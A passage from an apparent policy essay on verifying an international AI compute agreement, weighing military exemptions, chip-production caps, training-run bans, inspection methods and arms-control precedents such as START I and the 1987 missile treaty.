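Any fixed ceiling would also become less safe as algorithms improved. If they keep improving at the recent rate, in three years one group of 128 H100s could take 338 days to match what 10²⁶ FLOP achieves today. A and B would regularly have to lower the ceiling or shrink the groups. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could revise the limits when tests show that a new model has matched an older one while using less compute. Armed forces would probably resist each reduction, so the original agreement would need to provide for these reductions.

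### Would inspectors expose military secrets?

Armed forces could object that even light inspection reveals too much, and for some measurements they would be right. A live power meter might show that an intelligence agency's computers had become unusually busy just before an operation. Sensors close to the chips could reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which outsiders used physical signals from chips to work out the structure of AI models and even their internal numbers. A military would have good reason not to let a rival keep raw recordings of such measurements.

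Inspectors do not need the raw recordings, however, because a sealed device could analyse them on site and report only "training" or "no training", like the information barriers physicists have proposed for naval fuel. The military could also report its electricity use as a monthly total. That would hide which days were busy and still help to reveal a 234-day run, but it would come too late for a 56-hour one.

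The number and location of the chips are harder to keep secret, since any ceiling depends on knowing them. Rivals have exchanged similar information before. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1991 START I treaty to confidentially exchange the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons. Under a 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles, each could station monitors at the gates of certain former missile plants for up to 13 years. The monitors could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the plants.

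Gate checks could stop chips from leaving a site, but they would be much less likely to catch a trained model being taken out. The precedent supports counting exempt chips more than it supports relying on gate checks to control their use.

A and B might also begin without inspectors. Belfield notes that the first arms control agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites and intelligence. He would limit inspections to the largest data centres and design the inspections to protect trade secrets. Satellites could help B confirm A's large exempt sites, but B would still need some access to learn how A was using them.

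### Does any uninspected use defeat the cap?

Other critics would object to any gap in inspection, since a single secret training run could produce a dangerous system. This objection is weaker against the production cap than against the ban on large training runs. Once inspectors have counted a chip at the factory, it uses up part of the cap whatever its owner does with it, so a military cannot increase the world's supply of chips by hiding its programs.

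The ceiling alone, however, would not stop A from breaking the training ban. A site with 5,000 H100-equivalents and fast links between them could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three days. An exemption that let A keep inspectors away from the links would therefore be very hard to defend. If inspectors could check the links but not the programs, A could still misuse each group of 128 separately. The remaining risk would be a months-long run at roughly the scale of the lower limit.

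No policy would remove uninspected computing entirely. The draft by Scher and colleagues would itself leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says that countries might hide small data centres even if inspectors monitored the large ones. An exemption should therefore be judged by how much uninspected computing it would add. If A's armed forces would otherwise keep 50,000 chips secret, an exemption would be an improvement if it led them to declare all of those chips, keep 20,000 under light inspection and move the rest to civilian sites. If they would otherwise have accepted full inspection, the exemption would weaken the agreement with no benefit. B could not be sure which was true, and A's negotiators would have reason to claim that they needed the exemption in either case.
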